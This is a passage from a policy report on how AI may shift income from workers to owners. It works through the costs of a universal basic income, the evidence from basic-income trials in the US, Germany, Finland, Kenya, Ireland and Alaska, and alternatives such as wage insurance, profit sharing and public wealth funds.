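Restrepo's result differs from the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model mostly because the two have different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with a world that had no computing at all, so people in the zone give up nothing they had before. Today's workers rely on a lot of capital, which its owners could move to other uses. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker without any capital produces exactly what she would earn under full automation, which is 36% of her starting pay. Restrepo's guarantee could therefore hold even if pay fell well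 below today's level. He accepts that the argument also fails if workers in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

Restrepo also distinguishes two paths to AGI. If computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Pay for a particular skill can then drop suddenly, while people whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large premiums.

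### Institutions and the pace of change

Both models assume that firms automate a task once it is possible and profitable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't think institutions should stay as they are, and ask how testing could become faster.

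If they are right, pay has a better chance of keeping up, because slower automation leaves more time for capital to accumulate. Data on AI use partly support them: it has spread quickly among US workers but still takes up only a small part of their hours. A mandate may not remove the delay. Many staff at the Chinese medical-device company ignored its usage target or padded their queries to meet it.

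Slow change doesn't settle how income is divided in the end. In Restrepo's model, the labour share approaches zero however long the transition takes.

### The labour share so far

The labour share of income in the US business sector outside farming stayed above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. By the third quarter of 2025 it was about 54%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't be the main cause, though it may have contributed recently.

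If AI were already moving a lot of income from workers to owners, companies that use it should be more profitable. In February 2026, the economist Torsten Slok found no sign of this in the profit margins of large US companies other than the seven biggest technology firms, according to Fortune. Competition may have led companies to pass the gains on to customers, or the gains may have been small.

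Payments to AI companies are still small compared with wages. OpenAI took in about $13 billion worldwide in 2025, while US employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages, about 1,000 times as much. AI companies have grown very fast since then, but even ten times OpenAI's 2025 revenue would equal 1% of US wages.

This comparison can understate how much income AI moves. If a firm replaces a $60,000 worker with $10,000 worth of AI, the AI company's revenue rises by $10,000, but wages fall by $60,000. The other $50,000 goes to the firm's owners or customers. The comparison can also overstate the shift, because a firm that buys AI and keeps all its staff may not cut wages.

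### Who gains when every worker needs AI

If employers had to buy AI for every worker, the cost would depend mostly on how much each person used. Among US firms that pay their bills through Ramp, heavy adopters at first spent about $34 per employee per month. For about 160 million US workers, that would be $65 billion a year, or 0.5% of wages. The software company that doubled its output was spending $856 per developer per month by April 2026. At that rate, the total would be about $1.6 trillion a year, or 13% of wages. Few jobs would need as much AI as programming, but payments could become that large if AI agents did much of the work.

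AI companies would gain most from a mandate if customers couldn't easily switch products. Suppose AI adds $100 a month to the value of a worker's output and costs $34, leaving $66 for the employer and the worker to share. If the employer has built all its procedures around one product, the seller could raise the price to $90 and leave them $10. Competing sellers, and free models that firms can run on their own computers, limit how much it can charge. AI companies also pay some of the money to companies that make chips and run data centres. Workers can get a little of it back if their pension funds own shares in these companies.

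Usage targets encourage pointless queries, which can raise AI companies' revenue without producing any gain for employers and workers to share. Employers with a lot of power to set wages might recover some of the cost of these queries by holding down pay.

The same AI subscription costs much more relative to wages in some countries than in others. A tool that costs $34 a month adds 0.7% to the cost of a worker who earns $5,000 a month and 11% to the cost of one who earns $300. If it saves each of them 5% of their working time, it pays for itself only with the higher-paid worker. Rockall and colleagues point out that firms in countries with cheap labour may sensibly keep using people for tasks that machines could do. A multinational that requires AI in all its offices could therefore lose money on the tool in the offices where wages are lowest.

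Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better access and preparation would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

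Countries that buy AI from abroad also send part of the gain to foreign owners. If a firm in Kenya replaces a local clerk with an American AI service, part of the money that paid the clerk's wages goes to the American company, and the rest stays with the Kenyan firm and its customers. A country with few AI companies can still benefit if the service is cheap and its firms use it well, but its government will find it harder to tax a foreign company's profits to help the clerk.

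## Universal basic income

One way to help people who lose income to AI is to give everyone money. A *universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, without a means test or a work requirement. Prochazka (2026), in *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*, cites much the same definition from the Basic Income Earth Network, an association of researchers and campaigners. It has five parts:

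- *Cash.* People can spend it on anything, unlike food stamps.
- *Regular.* It keeps coming. Taiwan sent every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (about US$320) in 2025, but these were one-off payments and nobody could plan around the next one.
- *Individual.* Each person gets their own payment, so a couple gets twice as much as someone living alone.
- *Universal.* Rich people get it too.
- *Unconditional.* Recipients don't have to look for work or prove that they need help.

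A *guaranteed minimum income* tops up people's income to a set floor. If the floor is $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $2,000. If she earns another $1,000, she loses $1,000 of the top-up and is no better off. With a *negative income tax*, the payment shrinks by only part of each extra dollar earned.

American cities use the term "guaranteed income" for a fixed monthly payment to a selected group, usually people on low incomes. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 such trials in the United States between 2017 and 2025. None was universal, and all were temporary.

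### How a UBI can equal a negative income tax

Under a UBI, a person who earns $10,000 a year and another who earns $70,000 would each get $12,000 and pay 30% tax on everything they earn. Under a negative income tax, the government would subtract 30% of each person's earnings from $12,000. It would pay them the result if it is positive, and they would owe that amount if it is negative.

| | Earns $10,000 | Earns $70,000 |
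|---|---|---|
| UBI payment | +$12,000 | +$12,000 |
| Tax on earnings | −$3,000 | −$21,000 |
| **Income under the UBI** | **$19,000** | **$61,000** |
| Negative income tax | +$9,000 | −$9,000 |
| **Income under the negative income tax** | **$19,000** | **$61,000** |

Each person ends up with the same income under either policy and keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar earned. But the UBI costs $24,000 on paper and the negative income tax only $9,000, because the UBI gives the high earner $12,000 and then takes it back in taxes.

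In practice, a UBI and a negative income tax differ mainly in timing. A UBI is paid regardless of what someone earned last month, while a negative income tax requires up-to-date records of earnings, so a person who loses her job in March may have to wait for the payment to reflect her lower income.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost:

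270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

This is the *gross cost*. In the 2025 fiscal year the federal government spent about $7 trillion and collected about $2.7 trillion in personal income tax, so the UBI would cost more than the income tax brings in. It would still leave a single person with no other income below the official poverty line of about $16,000.

The *net cost*, the amount that moves from some people to others, is much smaller. This rough estimate divides the adults by income into five groups of 54 million. The average incomes below are invented, but they give a total of $16.2 trillion, roughly what Americans report on their tax returns. A new 20% tax on all of that income, on top of existing taxes, would raise $3.24 trillion.

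| Average income | UBI | New tax | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 | +$11,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
| $65,000 | $12,000 | $13,000 | −$1,000 |
| $170,000 | $12,000 | $34,000 | −$22,000 |

The three poorer groups gain $23,000 × 54 million, or $1.24 trillion, and the two richer groups lose the same amount. This net cost is more than three-quarters of what the government spends on Social Security. Another drawback of the tax is that someone who already loses 30 cents of each extra dollar to tax would lose 50, whether or not she gains from the UBI overall.

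Some supporters would save money by abolishing other benefits. Food stamps, Supplemental Security Income (for poor people who are old or disabled) and the Earned Income Tax Credit (for low-paid workers) together cost very roughly $230 billion a year, so ending all three would cover about 7% of the gross cost. Ending them would also hurt some of the poorest people. A disabled person who gets the maximum Supplemental Security Income payment in 2026, $994 a month, would gain $6 a month but lose her food stamps.

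A bill in Taiwan proposes a smaller payment of another NT$10,000 to everyone, which would cost NT$236 billion, according to Prochazka. Making the payment monthly would cost NT$2.8 trillion a year, close to the roughly NT$3 trillion the central government planned to spend in total in 2026. NT$10,000 is only about a third of Taiwan's monthly minimum wage. If Taiwan also paid for the monthly payments with a flat tax, and its incomes were as unequal as in the American example, the net cost would be 38% of the gross cost, or about NT$1.1 trillion. Incomes in Taiwan are more equal, so the net cost would be lower.

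### The case from AI

The argument that AI makes a UBI necessary goes roughly like this:

1. AI will reduce many people's earnings.
2. The loss will last.
3. Insurance tied to work won't make up for it.
4. Equal cash for everyone works better than help aimed at the people who lost out.
5. The gains from AI can pay for it.
6. So governments should introduce a UBI.

**Will many people lose earnings?** So far the losses have fallen on particular groups, such as young workers in US occupations exposed to AI. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* that Andrea Nahles, who runs Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. About 46 million people work in Germany, so the loss would be roughly 0.1% of jobs a year before counting the new ones. Supporters of a UBI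 reply that the new jobs may go to different people, and that no government can set up a payment to everyone overnight. That is a good reason to build the payment system now, though a weaker reason to start making payments.

After earlier waves of automation, new kinds of work eventually appeared, and people needed help only until they found it. Dario Amodei accepts that this could happen again. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says long-term income support will probably be necessary if job losses are large and AI permanently lowers the demand for labour.

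Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside his essay, plans for three levels of disruption. At 5% unemployment it recommends measures such as training grants and wage insurance, and at 10% mainly more generous unemployment insurance. It mentions basic income only for "unprecedented" unemployment. US unemployment is about 4%, so even a company that expects a great deal of disruption isn't calling for a UBI yet. Waiting is risky because the change could be sudden. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise slightly before they collapse, which would give a government little warning.

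Unemployment insurance usually covers only people who have lost a job after working for some time, so it misses graduates who never found a first job and employees who stay on at lower pay. But a country can help the unemployed without a UBI. Finland, for example, pays a flat benefit indefinitely to jobseekers who haven't worked long enough to qualify for insurance (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021, *Removing Welfare Traps*).

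People lose means-tested help of this kind when they start to earn. The researchers calculated that an unemployed Finn who took a job at €2,000 a month lost about two-thirds of the pay to taxes and reduced benefits. A UBI avoids this problem, but a negative income tax or a benefit that shrinks more slowly could too.

**Is equal cash better than targeted help?** A UBI gives money to many people who have lost nothing. If AI put 5% of American adults, or 13.5 million people, out of work, the government could give each of them $92,000 a year for the net cost of the UBI.

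Supporters of universal basic income reply that a special benefit for people harmed by AI would have to identify them. Economists with payroll records for millions of workers disagree about whether AI, interest rates or remote work is the reason beginners are missing out on jobs, so a benefits office couldn't settle the question for one applicant. This is a strong objection to a special benefit, but not to ordinary unemployment benefits, which don't depend on whether AI caused the job loss. Kasy and Lehner (2026), in *Welfare for the 21st century*, give two better reasons for universal payments: recipients feel less stigma, and officials don't have to monitor them.

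The gains from AI can't pay for the UBI at present. If AI has raised US productivity by 0.7–1.2%, as workers' reports of time saved would imply, the gain is worth about $200–370 billion a year, less than a third of the UBI's net cost. In the IMF's model of the UK, AI eventually raises output by 10.6%. The same rise in the United States would be worth about $3.2 trillion a year at today's prices, and the UBI's net cost would equal about 40% of that.

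Governments would also have to tax those gains without driving them away. In *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, Kipper (2026) quotes German experts who think an AI tax would burden mid-sized firms and make the country less competitive.

AI could put many people out of work without raising total income much, so the claims about lost earnings and AI's gains may not both come true. A government could still fund a UBI by taxing existing incomes, as in the 20% example. But that would be ordinary redistribution from richer to poorer people, and the case for it doesn't depend much on AI.

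Martin Ford, who writes about automation, argues that if jobs stop providing people with money to spend, something else has to, or businesses will run out of customers (summarised in Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). But owners also spend money, and they could invest their gains in data centres and factories. Total demand might therefore hold up even if most households had much less, and the stronger objection to that outcome is that it would be unfair.

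### If people keep their jobs but earn less

Required AI use may lower people's pay even if they keep their jobs. Anthropic also mentions this possibility and warns governments against tracking only unemployment.

A UBI would compensate these workers badly. An employee's pay might fall from $60,000 to $57,000 after her employer makes AI compulsory and her skills become common. In the example above, she would get $12,000 and pay $11,400 in new tax, a gain of $600 against a loss of $3,000. Someone on $25,000 whose pay hadn't changed would gain $7,000, which may be justified for other reasons but not by AI mandates.

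*Wage insurance*, which replaces part of a fall in pay, fits this loss better. If it covered half the loss, the employee would get $1,500. But Amodei describes it as help for people who "have to take a lower-paying job", and she is still in the same job. Extending it to her would be risky, because an employer could cut her pay knowing that the insurance would cover half the cut.

A UBI could still help her indirectly. Kasy and Lehner point out that an income she would keep after quitting makes it easier to turn down bad pay or conditions, such as a pointless usage target. Her employer might then have to offer more. A benefit she gets only while employed has the opposite effect, because she would lose it along with her wages if she quit.

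In the German trial described below, though, recipients changed jobs no more often than other people and said they would accept about the same pay cut before quitting. The trial was small, and its payments ended after three years. On this evidence, compulsory AI use is a weak argument for a UBI unless it greatly lowers many people's pay.

### Whether people stop working

Most trials of basic income have looked at whether people work less when they get money for nothing. The main ones differ a great deal:

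| Place | Who got the money | Payment | Duration | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Non-profit organisations |
| Germany | 122 people living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | About 140,000 private donors |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | Government |
| Kenya | Whole villages | $22.50 a month | 2 or 12 years | The charity GiveDirectly |
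| Ireland | 2,000 artists | €325 a week | 3 years | Government |
| Alaska | Nearly all residents | $1,606 in 2019 | Permanent | State oil fund |

The strongest evidence that people work less when they receive a guaranteed income comes from a trial in Texas and Illinois by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the trial's 1,000 recipients with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. It also lowered the share of recipients in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points and their working time by one to two hours a week. Their partners reduced their working time by about as much.

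For each dollar of the transfer, the household's other income fell by 29 cents, so it gained 71 cents overall. People used the extra time mostly for leisure, and they didn't find better jobs. They felt better in the first year, but this effect was gone by the second. The results are reliable for a trial of this kind because 96% of participants answered the final survey.

Most other American trials were smaller and lost touch with many participants. Corinth and Mayhew found 30 randomised trials that reported effects on employment. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight because employment in a trial with 100 recipients can easily rise or fall by ten points by chance.

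In Germany, *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients, all aged 21 to 40, with 1,580 similar people who got nothing, and found no change in employment. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and some moved to part-time jobs. The government lost about €90 a month in taxes and social contributions for each recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, though this loss could be due to chance.

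This result is compatible with the American one, although they look very different, because the German estimate has a margin of error of five percentage points either way and so doesn't rule out a fall of 3.9. The German recipients benefited in a way that the Americans didn't. According to Kasy and Lehner, who have both evaluated trials of this kind, the German recipients' mental health and satisfaction with life improved a lot, and much of the improvement lasted after the payments stopped.

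Finland's trial tested the benefit trap. In 2017 the government replaced the unemployment benefits of 2,000 randomly chosen people with a basic income of €560 a month, which was about the same amount. Participation was compulsory, so the results don't depend on who volunteered. Recipients who stayed unemployed were no richer than before, but those who found work kept the €560. On average, someone who took a job at €2,000 a month lost 43% of the pay to taxes and reduced benefits, down from 66%.

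Recipients in the Finnish trial hardly worked more. Verho and colleagues found an increase of 1.5 days in the first year, from an average of 49 days, which could be chance. The increase was 6.6 days in the second year, but the government had also tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, which affected the comparison group more. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment* points out that the trial raised the reward for working by more than any realistic national policy could. The benefit trap therefore seems to matter less than supporters of a UBI often claim, at least for people who have few skills or have been out of work for a long time. Recipients also kept using employment services at a high rate, which undercuts the fear that people stop looking for work once nobody makes them.

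GiveDirectly's trial in Kenya comes closest to a real UBI, because it paid everyone in a village and promised some villages 12 years of payments. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that villages with a UBI had more businesses and higher revenues. People worked about as much as before, but more of them worked for themselves.

*Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* explains that other villages got monthly payments for only two years, or a single payment of $500. After two years all three groups had received about the same amount, so differences between them come from how the money arrived and what people expected next. According to Michigan Public (2023), the villages with single payments did best, and those expecting 12 years of payments did better than those expecting two. Expectations therefore matter a lot, which is a reason to interpret three-year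 trials elsewhere with care. Kenya's results may not apply to rich countries, where people can more easily borrow money to start a business.

**Ireland.** In 2022 the Irish government chose 2,000 artists at random from the eligible applicants and began paying them €325 a week. The artists spent more time and money on their art. A study that the government commissioned put the benefits at €1.39 for each euro of public money, but most of that came from placing a money value on the artists' greater wellbeing. The government announced a permanent successor in October 2025. The trial is good evidence about supporting artists, but it provides little evidence about what a payroll clerk would do with the same money, because many artists would like to do more of their work than they can afford to.

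Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Jones and Marinescu (2022), which found no effect on employment and a 1.8 percentage point rise in part-time work. Corinth and Mayhew mention a 2018 study in which people worked somewhat less. The dividend is permanent and nearly universal, unlike the payments in most trials, but it is small. In 2019 it came to $134 a month, about an eighth of the UBI in the cost example.

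Together, the trials suggest that with $1,000 a month, some people would work less but most would work about as much as before.

### What the trials can't show

*Taxes.* The recipients got extra money without paying a new tax to fund it. Under the 20% tax in the example, someone who earns $40,000 would gain a net $4,000, so she would have less reason to cut her hours than the Americans who gained $12,000. But she would also keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar she earned, which might make extra work less attractive, and the trials didn't test that effect.

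The closest evidence comes from four US experiments with a negative income tax between 1968 and 1980, in which the payment shrank as people earned more. Verho and colleagues note that participants worked less and women cut back more than men. However, many people dropped out or misreported their income, and attitudes to women's work have changed since.

*Prices.* Paying a thousand people spread over two states can't push up rents. But if every low earner in a city had several hundred dollars more each month and nobody built more flats, landlords could take some of it. A UBI funded by taxes would leave richer people with less money, so prices in general needn't rise much, but the prices of things that poorer people buy might. In Kenya, the researchers didn't detect a change in prices at nearby markets, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out, according to a passage from their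 paper quoted in the discussion of *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*.

The German trial gave a basic income to 122 people, too few to change the wages employers offered. If everyone had one and some people worked less, employers might have to raise pay to fill their vacancies. Some supporters of a job guarantee fear that employers would instead pay less, since workers could get by on lower wages. Kasy and Lehner think this is unlikely. In the standard models, wages would fall only if a UBI made people more eager to work or left them with worse alternatives.

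A short trial could understate or overstate the effect of a permanent UBI on how much people work. Someone who will receive payments for only three years may keep a job that she would leave if the money were permanent, or she may take time off during the trial because she can't afford to later. A short trial also can't show whether attitudes to work would change once a generation had grown up with a UBI.

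None of the trials took place in a labour market that AI had transformed. If jobs became very scarce, it would matter less that some recipients stopped working, because other people would want their jobs. The same fall in work would be harmful if employers still needed all those workers. Corinth and Mayhew also doubt that the American results would apply in an economy transformed by AI.

### Who supports it and who opposes it

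The best-known UBI supporters who cite AI run AI companies. Elon Musk said in 2018 that a universal income would be necessary if AI took over most jobs, according to the Texas television station KVIA. He now predicts a "universal high income" and expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years. A universal high income goes well beyond a UBI, which provides only a minimum income, and it assumes a vast increase in output. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and that people should own part of what AI produces.

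These executives know the technology well, but they also have an interest in the debate, because a promise that everyone will be looked after makes it easier to accept products that could replace workers. They may still be sincere, and Amodei has suggested funding a UBI by taxing "relevant companies", which could include his own.

Few American politicians have gone that far. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas in 2026, campaigned for an "AI dividend" that would give citizens a share of AI companies' profits, according to *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026). In 2025 Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman reintroduced a bill for a national trial of guaranteed income. Andrew Yang centred his 2020 presidential campaign on giving every adult $1,000 a month, at a time when voters were much less concerned about AI.

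Opponents of universal basic income have had more success than its supporters. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have banned local guaranteed-income programmes. In 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of people living on government payments as a fantasy. Some people on the left also prefer a job guarantee, because work gives people company and a sense of purpose as well as money.

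In Germany, leading conservatives have become more open to a basic income. In October 2026 the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he wanted to keep examining it as a response to AI, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). On 2 November Chancellor Friedrich Merz hinted at some sympathy for it at a government summit, as Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reports. Neither man presented a plan for introducing one.

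In November 2026, the British government instead backed a review by the former minister Alan Milburn, which proposes a means-tested allowance for young people who accept certain obligations. Lee (2026) objects in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income* that the allowance will still shrink as young people earn more. Milburn's plan does let them work part-time before the allowance starts to shrink, and the Finnish trial suggests that removing the reduction altogether might not put many more of them into work.

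Taiwan's bill for another NT$10,000 passed its first reading in May 2026 and was in committee in July. Its sponsors presented it as compensation for inflation, not as a response to AI. A separate bill would make such payments automatic, which would bring them closer to a basic income. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country with fewer than 50,000 people, went further in late 2025, when it began paying every resident citizen about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped to finance.

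## Alternatives to a basic income

Most alternatives to a basic income address one kind of loss at a time. They can pay more to each person they reach, but they miss people with other kinds of loss.

### Lost jobs

Unemployment insurance usually pays Americans part of their old wages for up to 26 weeks. In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would set national minimum benefits, cover more kinds of workers and extend payments to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Unemployment is about 4%, so the extension wouldn't apply yet. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes the bill as a safeguard against job losses from AI.

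Unemployment insurance already misses many people. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, benefit claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, perhaps partly because graduates without a first job can't claim. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes monthly payments for people who can't find a first job after a documented search, but only once unemployment is around 10%.

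The United States has already tried a benefit that depended on the cause of a job loss. From 1962 to 2022, its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme gave extra help to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Government investigators had to judge whether trade or something else, such as automation, had caused each layoff. They approved about 61% of petitions, according to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes a similar benefit for programmers and recommends repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead.

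### Wage insurance

The trade programme also offered wage insurance to people who lost a job and took a worse-paid one. The formula was:

yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

Suppose an accountant loses a job that paid $90,000 and finds one that pays $70,000. The formula gives her $10,000 a year for two years. But the programme also capped the total and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000:

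| Rules applied | Her total payment |
|---|---|
| Half the gap for two years | $20,000 |
| With the $10,000 cap on the total | $10,000 |
| With the $50,000 limit on new pay as well | $0 |

She would also have had to be at least 50. A version for professionals would need higher limits, and taxpayers who earn $40,000 might object to topping up a salary of $70,000. Even a total payment of $20,000 would cover only a tenth of her loss if her pay stayed $20,000 lower for ten years.

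Wage insurance worked well for the people it covered. Hyman and colleagues compared workers just old enough to qualify with those slightly too young, in a sample of 76,500. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the researchers subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same age groups among workers whose petitions had failed. Eligible workers were 8–17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned at least $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than those just too young, who averaged $68,630. They gained mainly by finding work sooner rather than by finding better jobs. The government more than recovered its costs through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

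Younger workers had to attend training to keep their extended benefits, which could have delayed their return to work and made wage insurance look better than it was. The researchers' simulations suggest this doesn't explain the result. Scale is a bigger worry, because fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible. In a national programme, people who found work sooner might take jobs from other applicants. Trials in Canada and Germany found much smaller effects, though few people took part. None of these programmes was designed for job losses from AI.

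### Lower pay in the same job

Wage insurance doesn't cover a pay cut in the same job. To avoid one, a worker needs some say over how her employer uses AI and who gets the savings.

The clearest clause on required use is in the agreement that the Writers Guild of America won from Hollywood studios after a 148-day strike in 2023. Studios could not require writers to use AI software such as ChatGPT, but writers could choose to use it if the studio consented. The agreement ran until May 2026.

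German law restricts measuring AI use more than requiring it. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the consent of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A dashboard of each worker's queries would very probably need consent. In January 2024, however, the Hamburg labour court refused to block ChatGPT at a company where staff could use it through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see how they used it. An employer might therefore be able to require AI use without the council's consent, but would struggle to enforce the requirement without measuring use.

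American unions have mostly won weaker rights. A 2023 agreement requires ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft, to tell its testers' union when AI may affect their work and to bargain over the effects if the union asks.

Unions have also traded their consent to new machines for a share of the savings. In 1960, employers at US West Coast ports agreed to pay $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for dockworkers, in return for being free to mechanise. The money went toward early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The fund protected registered dockworkers but not the people the ports would otherwise have hired later.

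France requires firms with at least 50 employees to share their profits, normally by this formula:

workers' share = ½ × (net profit − 5% of equity) × (wages ÷ value added)

*Equity* is the owners' capital, and *value added* is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Take a firm with €10 million in profit, €40 million in equity, €30 million in wages and €50 million in value added. Its workers get ½ × (10 − 2) × 0.6 = €2.4 million. If AI then lets the firm cut wages by €4 million, raising profit after tax by €3 million, the workers get ½ × (13 − 2) × 0.52 = €2.86 million. That returns less than €0.5 million of the €4 million they lost. The formula works badly here because its last term, wages divided by value added, shrinks as labour's share of the firm's income falls.

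Workers could also take their share of the gains from AI as shorter hours. OpenAI has suggested a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, workers would need to produce 25% more per hour. US workers report that AI now saves them an average of 34–53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

The main weakness of collective bargaining is that only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. Another problem is that a firm that shares its savings may lose business to one that doesn't. Anthropic makes a similar argument about firms that slow automation, and says any rules on its pace would have to apply to every firm.

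### Missing training

Government retraining has a mixed record. In a 2018 study, Hyman compared workers whose petitions to join the trade programme went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. The programme's training and extended benefits raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

Shorter courses tied to particular employers or industries have done better. In US randomised trials of such courses, earnings rose by more than a tenth, and in the best case by about a third. But the organisers screened applicants, most of whom had low-paid jobs or none, and the gains came largely from moving them into better-paid industries. A professional who used to earn $90,000 has fewer better-paid occupations to move into. She also has to guess which skills will still be valuable, given advances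 in AI, when she finishes the course.

If an employer requires staff to use AI, they also need time to learn it. Under US federal rules, training counts as paid working time unless it is voluntary, outside normal hours, unrelated to the job and involves no productive work. An employer must therefore pay hourly staff for compulsory AI training, but most salaried professionals have no right to extra pay. In the European Union, Article 13 of a 2019 directive on working conditions requires training to be free and count as working time if a law or collective agreement obliges the employer to provide it. A union could bring AI training under this rule by writing it into a collective agreement.

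A government could pay employers part of the cost of junior posts to keep them open. The law firm in the earlier example would need at least $65,000 for each junior.

Actual subsidies are usually far smaller. France began paying employers up to €8,000 per apprentice in 2020, and later a flat €6,000. New apprenticeships rose from about 370,000 in 2019 to about 850,000 in 2023, although a 2018 reform had also made them easier to offer. Much of the growth was among students in higher education, whom employers might have hired anyway. If employers would have hired 80 of every 100 subsidised juniors without the money, grants of €6,000 cost €30,000 for each extra job.

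Anthropic suggests tax credits for companies that move existing staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI, and Brookings suggests credits for retraining laid-off employees. Anthropic acknowledges that its credits could attract fraud and keep unproductive firms going. The credits would also not help graduates who haven't yet found a job.

### Shared ownership

If income moves from workers to owners, governments could make more people owners. They could do it in three main ways:

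| | What people receive | If AI profits disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | A regular payment, or public services | Payments fall, or the fund sells assets to maintain them |
| Capital account | A balance in their own name | The balance shrinks, which hurts most if they need it then |
| Share of computing power | AI to use or sell | The share may sell for less, even if it can do as much work |

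In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens, according to The Decoder. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June for a fund that would pay dividends and spend money on housing and other public needs. The money would come from a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies. MoveOn's *Tell Congress*, a petition supporting the bill, puts the fund's value at nearly $7 trillion.

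If such a fund paid out 4% a year, all of it to the country's 270 million adults, each would get:

$7 trillion × 4% ÷ 270 million = about $1,040 a year

That is $86 a month, less than a tenth of the $1,000 basic income in the earlier example. If share prices fell by 60%, it would be about $35 a month. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a smaller stake, 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the $850 billion valuation reported in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), that stake would pay each adult about $6 a year.

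Sanders compares his fund to those of Norway and Alaska. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. Unlike oil, for instance, AI companies can partly move abroad. Still, 70% of Americans favour making AI companies share stock with a public fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

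A government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to regulate it lightly. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

Capital accounts give each person a balance instead of a claim on a common fund. The US government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes accounts of technology shares for adults. Anthropic would extend the children's scheme first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, then to everyone of working age. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move house, and shares in AI companies could provide some of the funding. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in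 five years and $3,900 in twenty. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future.

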